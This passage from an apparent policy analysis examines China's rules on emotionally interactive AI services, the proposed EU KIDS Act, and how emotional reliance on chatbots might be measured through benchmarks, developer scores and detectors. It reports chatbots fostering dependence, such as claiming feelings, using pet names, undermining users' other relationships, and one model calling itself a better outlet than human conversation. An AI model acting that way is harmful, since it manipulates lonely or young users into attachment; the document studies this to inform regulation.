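Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, support the Measures but find "emotional interaction" too vague. They worry that ordinary help with a task could come under strict rules and draw regulators' attention away from riskier services. They suggest looking at whether the interaction continues over time, adapts to a particular user, goes beyond a task into comfort, and serves mainly to build a relationship. A service wouldn't need to meet all four criteria.

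Three of these concern the conversation, but the last concerns the service's main purpose. Dong and Wang's proposed wording would go further and cover services whose main function or characteristic is to create, maintain or strengthen a continuous emotional relationship. That would make the law clearer but reintroduce intended purpose. System B would clearly be covered, but System A's provider could say that the system's main function is answering questions, however many people use it for comfort.

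Their criticism of the word "provider" is easier to accept. The draft defined it, but the final text doesn't, and neither distinguishes a company that offers a chatbot to the public from one that supplies the underlying model. Dong and Wang would put most duties on the company offering the chatbot, because it controls the product and its relationship with users. A model supplier would have further duties if it knew, or should have known, about a risky use. This would help in cases like System B, whose provider didn't train the model.

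Dong and Wang also object that the Measures identify vulnerable people only by age. A healthy 70-year-old gets special protection, but a 40-year-old with severe depression gets only the general rules on distress. Dong and Wang want mental condition to count too, and want providers to assess users before giving them access to the most immersive features, much as a bank checks whether an investment suits a customer. The assessment would determine which features and safeguards each user gets, and users could challenge the result.

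This proposal would address a real gap, but it has serious drawbacks. Everyone who wanted a companion might have to answer questions about their mental health, and people who feared restrictions could lie. Dong and Wang recognise the privacy risk and would prohibit companies from using the results for commercial profiling or pricing. They also insist that the results should not normally exclude anyone from a service. That is hard to reconcile with their proposal to require a designated contact's consent before a person with mental health problems could use an emotional companion.

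### How Fudan's comparison holds up

Xin compares the Chinese draft with the 2025 laws of New York and California. In her account, the American laws treat AI as a neutral tool and users as rational individuals who choose their own relationships, so the state intervenes mainly when someone is at risk of suicide or self-harm. The Chinese approach treats users as vulnerable and as members of families and communities. For example, providers in California refer a suicidal user to a crisis service, while under the Chinese draft they would also contact someone the user knows.

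She supports this with the history of California's SB 243. An early version banned unpredictably timed rewards that encourage minors to keep using a chatbot. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the evidence of addiction didn't justify government intervention, and legislators removed the ban. They also dropped mandatory outside audits after industry groups opposed them.

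Xin's contrast was fair for those two laws and still largely holds for adults, but newer state rules, such as Colorado's ban on unpredictable rewards, have made it less sharp for minors. The Chinese text has also moved a little closer to the American laws, because the CAC removed the human takeover provision and narrowed the consent rule. Xin acknowledges that neither country has shown that its approach works.

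### The price of watching users' emotions

To detect overdependence, a provider must also analyse the conversations of people who are not dependent. The Measures require providers to protect privacy while identifying safety risks, but don't explain how to do both. In *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), an August interview with Legal Affairs Reference, Xin said that how far platforms should intervene remained an open question.

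Users can copy or delete their chat history, and a provider may not share their chats with third parties without explicit consent, unless another law provides otherwise. The protection for training data is weaker than in the draft. A user's comments about her depression probably count as sensitive, because Chinese law treats medical information that way, but an account of a quarrel with her sister may not.

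The Measures also regulate political content. The same article that bans induced dependence prohibits content that endangers national security, incites subversion of state power or promotes "historical nihilism", an official term for accounts of history that the Communist Party rejects. Training data must conform to "socialist core values". A companion may therefore have to respond cautiously when a user is distressed about the government.

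These political rules apply to what the chatbot generates and don't prohibit a user from confiding political views. But software that searches conversations for signs of despair could also search them for dissent. Users who realize this may be less willing to confide, including about suicidal thoughts.

### What has changed since July

So far, the most visible effect is that companies have withdrawn features from general assistants. Sixth Tone reports that Tencent removed AI companions from its assistant Yuanbao on 30 June. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen did the same by 15 July. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026) reports that Doubao's stated reason was "product function adjustments", but that state media confirmed the shutdowns were made to comply with the rules.

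ByteDance and Alibaba left their assistants online. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026) distinguishes user-designed characters from agents that shop or make bookings, which the companies kept. The companies therefore seem to have assumed that the rules cover persistent characters but not ordinary assistants. They haven't tested that view in public, and users can still talk to an ordinary assistant about personal matters such as a divorce.

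Companies also removed more than the Measures required. People had used the characters for language practice and scene writing as well as romance. The Measures exempt education that doesn't involve continuous emotional interaction, but separating a language tutor from a virtual boyfriend takes work, and a company may find it cheaper to remove both.

Doubao sent its users to Maoxiang, a companion app that ByteDance also owns. Other chatbot apps reported an influx of users and began checking identities. Moving the characters to dedicated apps makes them easier to supervise but doesn't reduce users' attachment to them. According to Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026), a 24-year-old student had talked to a character on Doubao for more than five hours a day and experienced the shutdown as a breakup. Another woman had exchanged over 35,000 messages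 with a copy of her former boyfriend. She said the copy had kept her attached to the past, but she paid for a replacement on another platform when Doubao removed it.

These interviews show that a safety rule can itself cause distress when a company complies by deleting a relationship, though they don't show how common such grief is among Doubao's 382 million monthly users. The Measures require providers to give advance notice before ending a service but set no minimum period. Qwen announced on 4 July that it would disable human-like agents on 10 July. Doubao gave its users until 15 October before their data would become unrecoverable. Chen Yu, who studies AI companionship at Fudan, told Sixth Tone that platforms should let people save memories, move their characters and mourn.

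Earlier enforcement mostly concerned sexual content. MiniMax's companion app Glow disappeared from several app stores in April 2023 because of pornographic material. In June 2025, Shanghai's internet regulator summoned the company behind another app, Zhumengdao, over vulgar content that harmed minors. These cases show that regulators could act before the Measures existed, but they don't show whether regulators will punish a company for making adults dependent on its app.

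The fines would hardly deter a large company. *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* (Duball) gives the maximum as 100,000 yuan in ordinary cases and 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, where there is harm to life or health. An order to suspend a service or remove it from app stores would cost ByteDance far more, and that risk probably explains the quick withdrawals better than the fines do.

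### Applying the Measures to Systems A and B

Suppose both products had as many users in China as in the EU. System B, the companion app, would clearly be covered. Its 300,000 monthly users are three times the threshold, so its provider would have to submit an assessment even if the app had launched before the Measures took effect. The open-weight model doesn't change that, although the model developer's own responsibilities are unclear.

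System B could not act as the 15-year-old's partner or relative. It is less certain whether it could be a devoted best friend, because the ban also covers other "virtual intimate relationships" without defining them. At 15, the teenager wouldn't need a parent's consent for the services still allowed, but the provider would have to use the minor mode.

The rules for System A, the general assistant, depend on whether its conversations make it a continuous emotional service. If so, its 60 million users put it far above the threshold, and both the adult and the teenager get the same protections as on System B. If its provider persuades the CAC that it offers only a general assistant, the older rules on generative AI still apply, but the two-hour reminder and the duty to notice dependence don't. The provider could strengthen its case by removing custom characters, as ByteDance did, even if the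 woman never used one.

Whether the rules apply may also depend on where the provider is based. Jia and Long thought the draft's wording could cover services offered from abroad to people in China. Latham & Watkins thinks the final text probably doesn't cover offshore providers because, unlike the 2023 rules, it doesn't mention them.

If the Measures did cover System A, the woman would get one reminder to watch the time, two hours into her usual three-hour conversation. The provider might also notify her that she is talking to an AI if it decided that she was becoming dependent. The ban on inducing dependence could require more, such as a less flattering model or replies that encourage her to ring a friend, but only if the CAC interprets it that way.

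## What would the proposed EU KIDS Act change?

On 17 September 2026, the European Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act ("EU Keeping Internet Digital Spaces Accountable and Trustworthy", COM(2026) 681), which includes rules against emotional dependence on chatbots. These rules would protect only people under 18, while China's Measures address the same problem for users of any age. According to the Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, the act should protect minors from risky digital services and AI systems and replace diverging national rules with uniform ones.

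The proposed EU KIDS Act would let teenagers open their own social media accounts only from the age of 15, and most press coverage focused on this rule. Dreyer writes in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* that it is a very small part of the draft, which has more than 40 articles and deals almost entirely with how companies design their services. Member states have traditionally handled youth protection in the media because it meant judging content, which falls under their power over culture. Focusing on design probably makes it easier for the EU to act. As a regulation, the act would apply directly in every member state.

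The EU KIDS Act is still a proposal. The public could comment until 26 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act*, and the Commission will summarise the responses for the European Parliament and the Council. Both have to agree on a text, and neither appeared to have adopted a position by early December.

### One set of duties for both kinds of chatbot

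The proposal defines two categories, AI companions and general conversational chatbots. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, finds that these definitions can cover both dedicated companion apps and general-purpose assistants. A product's category is hard to predict, but it makes little legal difference because Article 14 imposes the same duties on both categories if minors can access the product.

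This clearly departs from sorting systems by intended purpose. The provider of System A, the general assistant, couldn't avoid Article 14 by saying it built the product for spreadsheets, nor could the provider of System B, the companion app, avoid it by advertising the app as a creative writing tool. The 15-year-old would have the same protection on both systems, unlike under the US Senate's GUARD Act.

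A chatbot's purpose could still matter in borderline cases, such as whether a pet shop's support bot or a Spanish tutoring bot counts as a general conversational chatbot under the definitions. In the Euronews opinion piece *The EU KIDS Act* (2026), the lawyer Peter Caddock warns that companies could face new obligations even if their services aren't aimed at children. They could, but a rule limited to services aimed at children would miss most general assistants.

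The age trigger works much as it does in New York's 2026 law. The design duties apply by default until the provider establishes through an age check that the user is over 18 (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*).

### What Article 14 would require

Article 14(1)(a) would require providers to avoid design features and system behaviours that simulate interpersonal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" in minors. Unlike the AI Act's bans, this rule would not require significant harm, a manipulative technique or an exploited vulnerability.

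Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the rule more strongly, saying that chatbots could no longer act as human friends to minors. But Roeingh points out that the rule doesn't ban emotional engagement. A chatbot could comfort a boy whose best friend has moved away, and he could come back the next day. The rule becomes relevant when the chatbot acts upset because he is leaving, presents itself as irreplaceable or draws him away from other people.

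By default, Article 14(1)(b) would bar a chatbot from using information or analysis from a minor's earlier interactions in later conversations, except where safety requires it.

Providers must also assess the risks before release and keep monitoring them afterwards. Micro and small enterprises, which in EU law normally means firms with fewer than 50 employees, are exempt from the monitoring. This exemption is awkward because the harm builds up slowly. Roeingh imagines a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, tells the child it missed them and promises always to be there, a pattern that may take weeks to show. System B's provider could well be small enough for the exemption. It would then have to predict the pattern before release but wouldn't have to check whether it appeared.

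For children under 13, a parent would have to enable and control access through parental tools. Galissaire doubts that parents can handle this much responsibility. In the YouGov survey of French families, parents reported that 26% of 11- and 12-year-olds used general-purpose AI weekly, well below the children's own figure. Only 32% of parents felt sufficiently supported in guiding their children. Requiring parents to switch access on is better than letting them switch it off, because the chatbot stays blocked if a parent does nothing. The requirement fails if a child claims to be older and passes the age check.

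The last group of rules concerns chatbots, such as Snapchat's My AI, that are built into social networks, video-sharing platforms and games. Companies may not activate these chatbots automatically, display them prominently or encourage minors to use them, and opting out must be easy. These rules are probably the easiest parts of Article 14 to enforce, because an inspector can open an account as a 16-year-old and look at the screen. They don't affect what happens once a teenager chooses to start talking to the chatbot.

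### The memory problem

A chatbot that remembers details from earlier conversations can seem to know the user. Recital 32 of the proposal gives two reasons for restricting persistent memory: it lets a system accumulate sensitive information, and it can reinforce harmful patterns of interaction over time.

But memory can also protect a child. Suppose the 15-year-old tells System A about suicidal thoughts late one night, then asks the next afternoon for help with a history essay and adds that there is no point in handing it in. If the system retains the earlier conversation, it has good reason to treat this remark as a warning. Otherwise, it may respond as if the pupil were just bored and offer a cheerful tip about deadlines.

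The safety exception is meant for this case, so System A could use the disclosure. Colorado's August draft has a similar exception, but New York's law has none.

Even with the exception, a provider can't always tell at the time what will matter for safety later. An explicit mention of suicide is easy to recognise. But if the teenager had only said they were giving away their guitar, the remark might become alarming a week later, after several others like it. A provider that discards such remarks will miss some crises. If it keeps every conversation in case one becomes relevant, it accumulates the sensitive information that Recital 32 warns about.

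It is also unclear what a chatbot may do with a disclosure it is allowed to remember. Repeating a crisis line number is surely permitted. Opening the next conversation with "I've been thinking about what you told me. Are you all right?" might be good care, but remarks like this also make a chatbot feel like a friend.

A provider could handle both difficulties by keeping a separate safety record. System A might record that the teenager disclosed suicidal thoughts and the date, keep this for a month, and use it only to decide when to suggest help. It would delete the name of the classmate the teenager had quarrelled with. This would probably satisfy the exception, though it wouldn't help with the guitar.

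The ban on memory between conversations applies "by default", so someone may be able to switch memory back on. If a teenager can do that alone with one tap, the ban offers little protection. Its effect also depends on what counts as one conversation. If a chat thread that stays open for six months is a single conversation, the chatbot can remember all of it.

There is little evidence that forgetting weakens attachment. Memory had little effect in the British and Google DeepMind trials, although their participants were adults. BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026) lists memory, emotional mirroring, human-like design and constant availability as four features that create relationship-like engagement, and a chatbot without memory can still have the other three. Forgetting would also be inconvenient, since a pupil would have to explain each time which novel the class is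 reading. The rule is easier to justify as protection for a child's private disclosures, which are sensitive whether or not the child becomes attached.

### Who can tell what is likely?

Roeingh considers the phrase "likely to create emotional dependencies" the hardest problem, because a provider must predict when attachment will turn into dependency, and the same design may affect a 10-year-old differently from a 17-year-old. The proposal's rule for social media is easier to apply because Article 9, which prohibits designs "intended or likely" to encourage compulsive use, also names specific ones, such as autoplay and notifications that pull minors back. It is easy to check whether a video starts by itself, but nobody can tell from a single reply whether a chatbot's sympathy will make a child dependent.

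A direct test would be ethically difficult because researchers would have to give children a chatbot they suspect causes dependency and wait to see whether it does. The British trial involved only adults, so it doesn't show how likely dependency is among 12-year-olds.

One reply is that the law needn't wait for such a trial. Providers already have enough evidence to stop chatbots from making children feel guilty for saying goodbye, pretending to be lonely, or claiming to understand a child better than the child's friends do. Authorities could start with a list of these behaviours, like the one in Connecticut's act. A list would make the law enforceable in clear cases, but it would help less with a chatbot that is merely kind and available every night, where "likely" is hardest to judge.

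Roeingh also criticises Article 14 for not expressly addressing training, although the way developers train and reinforce a model can make its replies consistently agreeable and empathic. This gap may matter less in practice than it seems to, because the article covers "system behaviours". A provider therefore has to correct a clingy chatbot whether the clinginess comes from training or from a written persona. Behaviour is also easier to inspect than training. The gap matters more for System B, whose provider didn't train the model and can change only its persona, instructions and filters. If those changes aren't enough, the provider needs a different model, and nothing in Article 14 expressly requires the original model's developer to retrain it.

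### Why is there no minimum age?

Social media would get age limits that chatbots would not:

| User's age | Social networks and video-sharing services | AI companions and general chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | No account of their own; guardians can open some video services made for young children | Access through parental tools |
| 13 and 14 | A "mini account" that a parent sets up and supervises, for at most an hour a day | No comparable account limit, but the design duties apply |
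| 15 to 17 | Their own account, with protective design rules | The design duties apply |

Some politicians had wanted stricter rules. The European Parliament's internal market committee called for a minimum age of 16 for using social media and AI companions without parental consent, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025). In a resolution that November, the European Parliament (2025) noted that minors are more vulnerable to companions and chatbots because their cognitive abilities are still developing. Days before the Commission presented its proposal, TechSpot's *The European Union wants to ban chatbots and online games for kids*, citing Reuters, reported that the draft would keep children under 15 off chatbots too, but the published text does not.

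Galissaire asks why a 12-year-old may not have a social media account but may use an AI companion under parental supervision. She accepts that there may be good reasons for the difference but wants the Commission to support them with evidence. The best reason is probably that children use general assistants for schoolwork. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the US think tank the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Ambrose (2026) criticises American bills for copying bans and age checks from social media, and warns against cutting children off from beneficial tools.

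That argument is much weaker for an app that offers a 12-year-old a devoted AI girlfriend. The Commission could set a minimum age for companions alone, but lawmakers would then have to distinguish companions from general chatbots, a problem that the shared duties avoid. Providers would also have a reason to present their companions as assistants.

### Age checks and enforcement

An EU official told Euractiv that chatbots would have to use some form of age assurance. The law would distinguish strict verification from methods that infer age from clues such as a user's behaviour or bank card details. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said companies could use tools such as the Commission's age verification app, which reveals to a service only whether the user is old enough.

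LaCasse reports in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act* that CCIA Europe, the technology industry association, objects that age information, identity credentials and data linking children to their parents would attract cybercriminals. The app addresses part of this objection, since a service that receives only a yes or no has little worth stealing. The objection about parental data remains, because parental tools need some link between a parent and a child. Outside the industry, Agustín Reyna, who heads BEUC, also said that age verification raises serious privacy concerns and is not a "silver bullet".

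CCIA Europe also complains of overlapping laws, and here it has a point. National authorities and the AI Office would supervise chatbots through the AI Act's system, while social networks would fall under the Digital Services Act's. My AI is a chatbot inside a social network, so a complaint about how it treats a teenager could involve both systems. Galissaire notes that consumer law may apply as well, and that the proposal itself calls for coordination between authorities. The overlap is a reason to settle who investigates what, but it doesn't show that existing laws already cover emotional dependence.

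Accounts of the proposal differ on which companies it would bind. LaCasse describes the requirements as applying to very large platforms, which would have to submit compliance plans and have new products independently audited, with fines of up to 6% of global annual revenue. Article 14 very probably covers smaller providers too, because the exemption from monitoring for micro and small enterprises would otherwise be pointless. If only very large platforms had duties, System B would be outside the act. The audits may apply only to the largest services.

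Von der Leyen describes the act as "reversing the burden of proof", so that companies must show that their services are safe. This requirement is weaker if companies write their own risk assessments and no outsider checks them. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026) welcomes the single framework for companions and general chatbots, and finds that existing EU law doesn't adequately address emotional dependency or harmful responses in a crisis. Its five recommendations concern Article 14 and the provisions that determine the article's scope and effect. The institute wants the protections to be clearly defined, independently verified and enforceable in practice. Independent verification would make the most difference for companion apps that are too small to fall under the strictest supervision.

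### What would change for the adult and the 15-year-old?

The act would give no lasting protection to the adult who talks to System A about her divorce. As in New York, she would get the version for minors only until the provider established that she was over 18. Many adults would pass an age check just to get the memory back. If the final rules let a provider estimate her age from her behaviour, she may not even need to take one. Months of messages about a marriage and a mortgage would be good evidence that she is an adult, so the same conversations that show her reliance could end her protection.

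The Commission also plans a Digital Fairness Act, which should address manipulative design more generally. For now, the adult has only the AI Act's notice and whatever protection the Digital Services Act provides.

The 15-year-old would gain much more. Neither system could simulate a relationship in a way likely to make the teenager dependent, and neither could by default bring up things they had confided earlier, except for safety. System B's provider might decide that a companion without these features isn't worth offering to minors and exclude them. If the teenager then moved to System A, the same duties would apply there. They could still find comfort in either product. The proposal's measures against addictive design might or might not shorten a three-hour conversation.

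The AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to entry into force. If the KIDS Act took as long, the 15-year-old would be an adult before its Article 14 applied.

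## Can emotional reliance be measured well enough to trigger a legal duty?

Several of the laws and proposals above assume that somebody can tell when a chatbot is making a person dependent. A regulator could try to measure the chatbot's behaviour, the user's behaviour or the user's state, but each leaves something out.

| What the law measures | How | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's behaviour | Simulated conversations, or an inspector working through the app | Whether any real person becomes dependent |
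| The user's behaviour | Minutes, number of visits, hour of the day | What the conversations are for, and time spent on other apps |
| The user's state | Questionnaires, or software that reads the chats | Dishonest answers, and anything the user never types |

### Testing the chatbot

A regulator could run simulated conversations before a model's release, without intruding on anyone's privacy. In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) gave 368 prompts to several language models. In every model, replies that encouraged companionship were much more common than replies that set a boundary. But each test is a single prompt, so it can't detect anything that builds up over time.

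*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested longer conversations by having a language model play four adult users, including a recently widowed retiree who opens with small talk. In conversations of up to 12 exchanges, the simulated user treated the chatbot more and more as a person, declared affection for it, handed decisions over to it, or did all of these. In control conversations, the same characters did none of these things. Other models then scored each of the chatbot's replies from 0, for keeping a boundary, to 3, for actively encouraging the attachment.

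The researchers ran 800 conversations with eight models that were free to consumers in April 2026. Average scores ranged from 0.14 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.99 for an older version of Grok. Large and small models from the same company behaved similarly, so the differences probably come from how each company trains its models, and companies can change their training.

Singh and colleagues used one judge made by Anthropic and one made by OpenAI. Both ranked the eight chatbots in almost the same order, which is reassuring because Anthropic's models came out best. But the Anthropic judge gave 52% of replies a score of 0, while the OpenAI judge gave that score to only 9%. In 10 of the 24 main comparisons, the judges disagreed about whether a particular kind of pressure had significantly raised a chatbot's score.

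Suppose a law put every chatbot with an average score above 1 in a stricter tier. None of the eight chatbots would be in that tier under the Anthropic judge's scores. But the OpenAI judge gave replies an average score of 1.26, and even the control conversations averaged 1.21. The test can support a claim that one chatbot encourages attachment more than another, but it can't yet support a fixed legal limit. A law could instead regulate only the worst performers, but some company would always be among them, even if they all improved.

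*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler test, checking whether a chatbot shows a particular behaviour at any point in a conversation of up to six exchanges. Twelve of the behaviours concern emotional dependence, such as using pet names, claiming to have feelings or undermining the user's other relationships. On average, ten recent models avoided these behaviours in only 35.0% of conversations. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest rate, at 59.7%.

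On some measures, the models did worse with simulated teenagers than with adults. For example, they were 20 percentage points less likely to give teenagers emotional support without claims of affection or exclusive availability. The simulated users often pushed hard, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. When outside experts reviewed a sample of the conversations, their majority view matched the automated judge in 83.3% of cases. That is decent for research, but a company facing a legal duty could dispute the one verdict in six where most experts disagreed with the judge.

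*CompanionBench* (2026), which compares 28 models, rules out using its results for certification and warns that a high score doesn't guarantee safety. Its conversations last 20 turns, and none of these benchmarks can test for the slow build-up that worries Roeingh.

Design features are easier to inspect. Rauh and colleagues had one researcher follow a script through each of five companion apps, including the paid features. The researcher also left each app unused for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see what notifications it sent. Pairs of researchers then annotated the recordings. They found 87 cases of misleading, hidden or delayed information and disagreed about only four. A consumer authority could already use this method, but it would reveal little about an assistant like System A because its screen is mostly an empty text box.

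### The scores that developers publish

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced an emotional-reliance test, which checks whether ChatGPT's replies break the company's own policies on unhealthy emotional dependence. A language model grades the replies. OpenAI has since added long simulated conversations and a separate test for users under 18.

Scores vary from one model to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report from August, gives GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 96.1% in the long conversations, against 98.9% for the model it replaced. The share of replies that broke the policy rose from 1.1% to 3.9%. OpenAI considered the two models largely comparable on this test, saw no increase in undesirable replies in its online experiments, and released the new one. A legal minimum of 97% would have triggered a duty over a difference that may be due to chance.

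On the test for under-18s, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.1%. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported an improvement on that score. OpenAI's *GPT-Live* reports that the score in voice conversations rose from 72% for the older voice mode to 91% for its successor. All these tests use deliberately difficult conversations, so the failure rates are much higher than in ordinary use. Anthropic tests user wellbeing more generally and reports that Claude Opus 5 performs comparably to Claude Opus 4.8.

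Scores for emotional reliance depend heavily on how it is defined, as results for GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, show. OpenAI gives the model a score of 96.5% for emotional reliance in long conversations. ImpactBench also tested a version of GPT-5.6 Luna, which avoided dependence-building behaviours in at most 59.7% of conversations, the best result of any model tested. Part of the gap arises because OpenAI counts single replies while ImpactBench counts whole conversations. But if each reply had an independent 96.5% chance of passing, about 81% of six-reply conversations would still pass. The rest of the gap probably comes from what each test counts as a failure, and perhaps from different versions of the model. If a law required a good score without naming the test, each company could choose a test on which its model scored well.

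### Counting hours

A provider already has records of how long people talk to its chatbot, how often they return and at what time of night, but these records don't measure dependence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with Claude, instructs its classifier to judge dependence by what happens when the AI is unavailable. If the user can function normally, the classifier should find no dependence, however heavy the use. It should not treat long conversations, repeated sessions or the sharing of vulnerable material as evidence of dependence.

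That is a sensible test, but to apply it directly a provider would have to cut people off, as some companies have done by closing. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping, according to research that Nguyen and colleagues cite. An ordinary outage is a gentler test, since the provider could see who came back within minutes and wrote about panicking, but some of those people would have panicked only because they had a deadline.

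Time of day is no better a measure of emotional reliance by itself. The woman who talks to System A at midnight may be lonely, but a nurse who works nights would have the same usage log.

### Asking users, or reading their chats

Researchers have developed several questionnaires to measure dependence. One, the LLM-D12, separates instrumental dependence, such as needing the chatbot to make decisions, from relational dependence, which concerns emotional engagement. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (2026) interprets the questionnaire on the assumption that dependence isn't necessarily dysfunctional. A high score is therefore a weak reason to restrict anyone, and people who expected a restriction could lie in their answers.

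Anonymous surveys avoid that problem and could show whether a provider has many overreliant users. They would have to be large, because if 0.15% of users were overreliant, even a survey of 10,000 would find only about 15 of them, and chance could make that as few as 8 or as many as 23.

Software can also look for signs in the chats. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on their 114 donated transcripts, which contain 12,726 turns by users. Three to five people labelled each transcript, and a label counted only if a majority agreed. The researchers then used three open language models to find each of the 14 behaviours. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of real cases found with the share of flags that are correct, and has a maximum of 1.

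Twelve of the 14 behaviours met the researchers' standard in at least one set-up. The standard included an F1 of at least 0.70. The table gives the best result for seven of the 14.

| Behaviour | Best F1 | Labelled cases |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming that only the AI can meet the user's needs | 0.957 | 16, in 5 transcripts |
| Deferring to the AI's emotional judgement | 0.931 | 87, in 13 transcripts |
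| Sharing one's private life | 0.848 | 608, in 35 transcripts |
| Depending on the AI for comfort | 0.784 | 178, in 16 transcripts |
| Treating the AI as a genuine companion | 0.700 | 457, in 58 transcripts |
| Having no need to talk to other people | 0 | 5, in 5 transcripts |
| Returning compulsively | 0 | 1, in 1 transcript |

The software never found the last two, which are among the clearest signs of overreliance, but there were too few examples for a fair test. Compulsion is also difficult to see in text, and the human labellers agreed less about it than about any other behaviour they could assess. Only 63 participants supplied usable timestamps. A detector would probably need to combine the chats with usage logs.

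The good scores are also likely to fall in practice. They come from the best of many set-ups, chosen using the same examples they were scored on. When judging each turn, the models could also read up to five later ones, which a live monitor wouldn't have. In the test sets, the user depended on the AI for comfort in one turn in five, compared with about one in 71 in the full transcripts.

That last difference can greatly reduce the share of flags that are correct. Suppose a detector finds 78% of such turns and 78% of its flags are correct in the test. If such turns were as rare as they are in the full transcripts, only about 17% of its flags would be correct. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because the researchers deliberately included difficult negative examples in the test, but they too warn against applying their precision figures to real use.

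### What happens when the problem is rare

The same arithmetic applies to whole populations. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 0.15%, or 150,000 people, are overreliant, and a detector flags 90% of them (its sensitivity). The detector's specificity is the share of other users it correctly does not flag. These figures are illustrative.

| Specificity | Overreliant users flagged | Other users flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
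|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 135,000 | 998,500 | 12% |
| 99.9% | 135,000 | 99,850 | 57% |
| 99.99% | 135,000 | 9,985 | 93% |

At 99% specificity, the detector flags about 1.13 million people and is wrong about nearly nine in ten of them. It also misses 15,000 overreliant people. Nobody has demonstrated a detector this accurate at real-world rates of overreliance.

The 0.15% figure comes from OpenAI's estimate of heightened attachment, which isn't the same as overreliance. Such estimates face the same difficulty, because a detector with 99% specificity would flag 1% of users even if none were overreliant, more than six times the 0.15% estimate. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* acknowledges a similar difficulty with mental health emergencies. Signs of dependence may be even rarer when counted by conversation. The Decoder's *Daddy, Master, Guru* reports that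 Anthropic found them in about 1 in 2,500 interactions with Claude.

Repeating the check would wrongly flag more people. If the detector ran every week and its errors were random, about 41% of ordinary users would receive at least one false flag within a year. A provider could remove most random errors by waiting for several flags in a row, but the detector would keep flagging a widower who chats affectionately every evening and also has plenty of friends.

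The same detector's flags would be correct much more often on a companion app. If 5% of System B's 300,000 users were overreliant, it would flag 13,500 of them and 2,850 others, so 83% of the flags would be correct. General assistants are harder to monitor because most people use them for things other than comfort, even though most people who want comfort from an AI go to a general assistant.

How much error a law can tolerate depends on what it requires once a user is flagged. If a detector wrongly flags a million people, a short prompt only shows them a message they didn't need, but locking their accounts or calling their relatives would be an unjustified intrusion. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that more intrusive responses should require stronger evidence, and that automated detection alone should never justify a drastic one. China's Measures roughly follow this principle, since signs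 of overdependence lead only to a notice.

Some useful steps fall between a notice and a lockout. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could ask a user who keeps deferring to it for their own view before it offers advice, or give several options instead of one answer. A person who didn't need this would lose a few seconds. Human review before stronger measures would catch some mistakes, but even with a detector that had 99.9% specificity, strangers would read the chats of some 235,000 people.

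### Do reminders and time limits help?

Tolerating errors makes sense only if the prompt does some good, and there is little evidence that it does. OpenAI encourages teenagers to take a break after long sessions, but its August report includes no figures on whether they do or whether this makes them less dependent. The deactivation trial by Zhao and colleagues found a small benefit from two weeks without AI assistants, but that is a very different treatment from a pop-up the user can dismiss in a second.

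Long thresholds also miss the kind of use that researchers have studied. In the British trial and the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI trial, people talked to chatbots for minutes a day, so neither China's two-hour reminder nor New York's three-hour reminder would normally have appeared. Someone who talks for three hours a night may well be at greater risk, but these trials can't show whether interrupting such a person helps.

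Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study people's relationships with chatbots, argue that reminding users a chatbot isn't human can harm those who are already distressed. Someone who turns to a chatbot because nobody else will listen usually knows it isn't human, and the reminder draws attention to the lack of a person to talk to. One participant in the study by Nguyen and colleagues felt sad about venting to an AI because it seemed she had no one else. Another, whose wife had been unfaithful, confided in Replika. When it responded by asking for his name, he grew angry and demanded that it pretend to be human for once. Neither was reacting to a legally required reminder, so these cases make the argument plausible but don't prove it.

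Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless propose reminders for some of the same people. When a user is repeatedly distressed about the relationship, the app would explain the limits of AI relationships and warn that a companion's memory or personality may change. The disagreement is about whether knowing this protects a distressed person or makes the distress worse. A trial could settle it by randomly assigning consenting users to a notice that the chatbot is software, a suggestion to contact a friend, or no message, and comparing their loneliness and use a month later. Researchers would have to report results for distressed users separately, because an average could hide harm to them.

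A notice also doesn't address what the model says in the rest of the conversation. In one ImpactBench test, a simulated user complained about a sister who kept giving unwanted advice. Gemini 3.7 Flash disclosed that it lacked human empathy, but under pressure it also called itself a "more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation." That conversation would satisfy a rule that required only disclosure.

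Compulsory breaks at least guarantee that the conversation stops. But *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes research in which Doubao users grieved when their characters disappeared and Replika users felt a similar loss after abrupt changes. A half-hour break is much milder, but it would come at a very bad time if it began just after someone had described a panic attack. A time limit for adults would therefore need an exception for crises, and software would again have to read the conversation to apply it.

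### Privacy, switching apps and the incentive not to look

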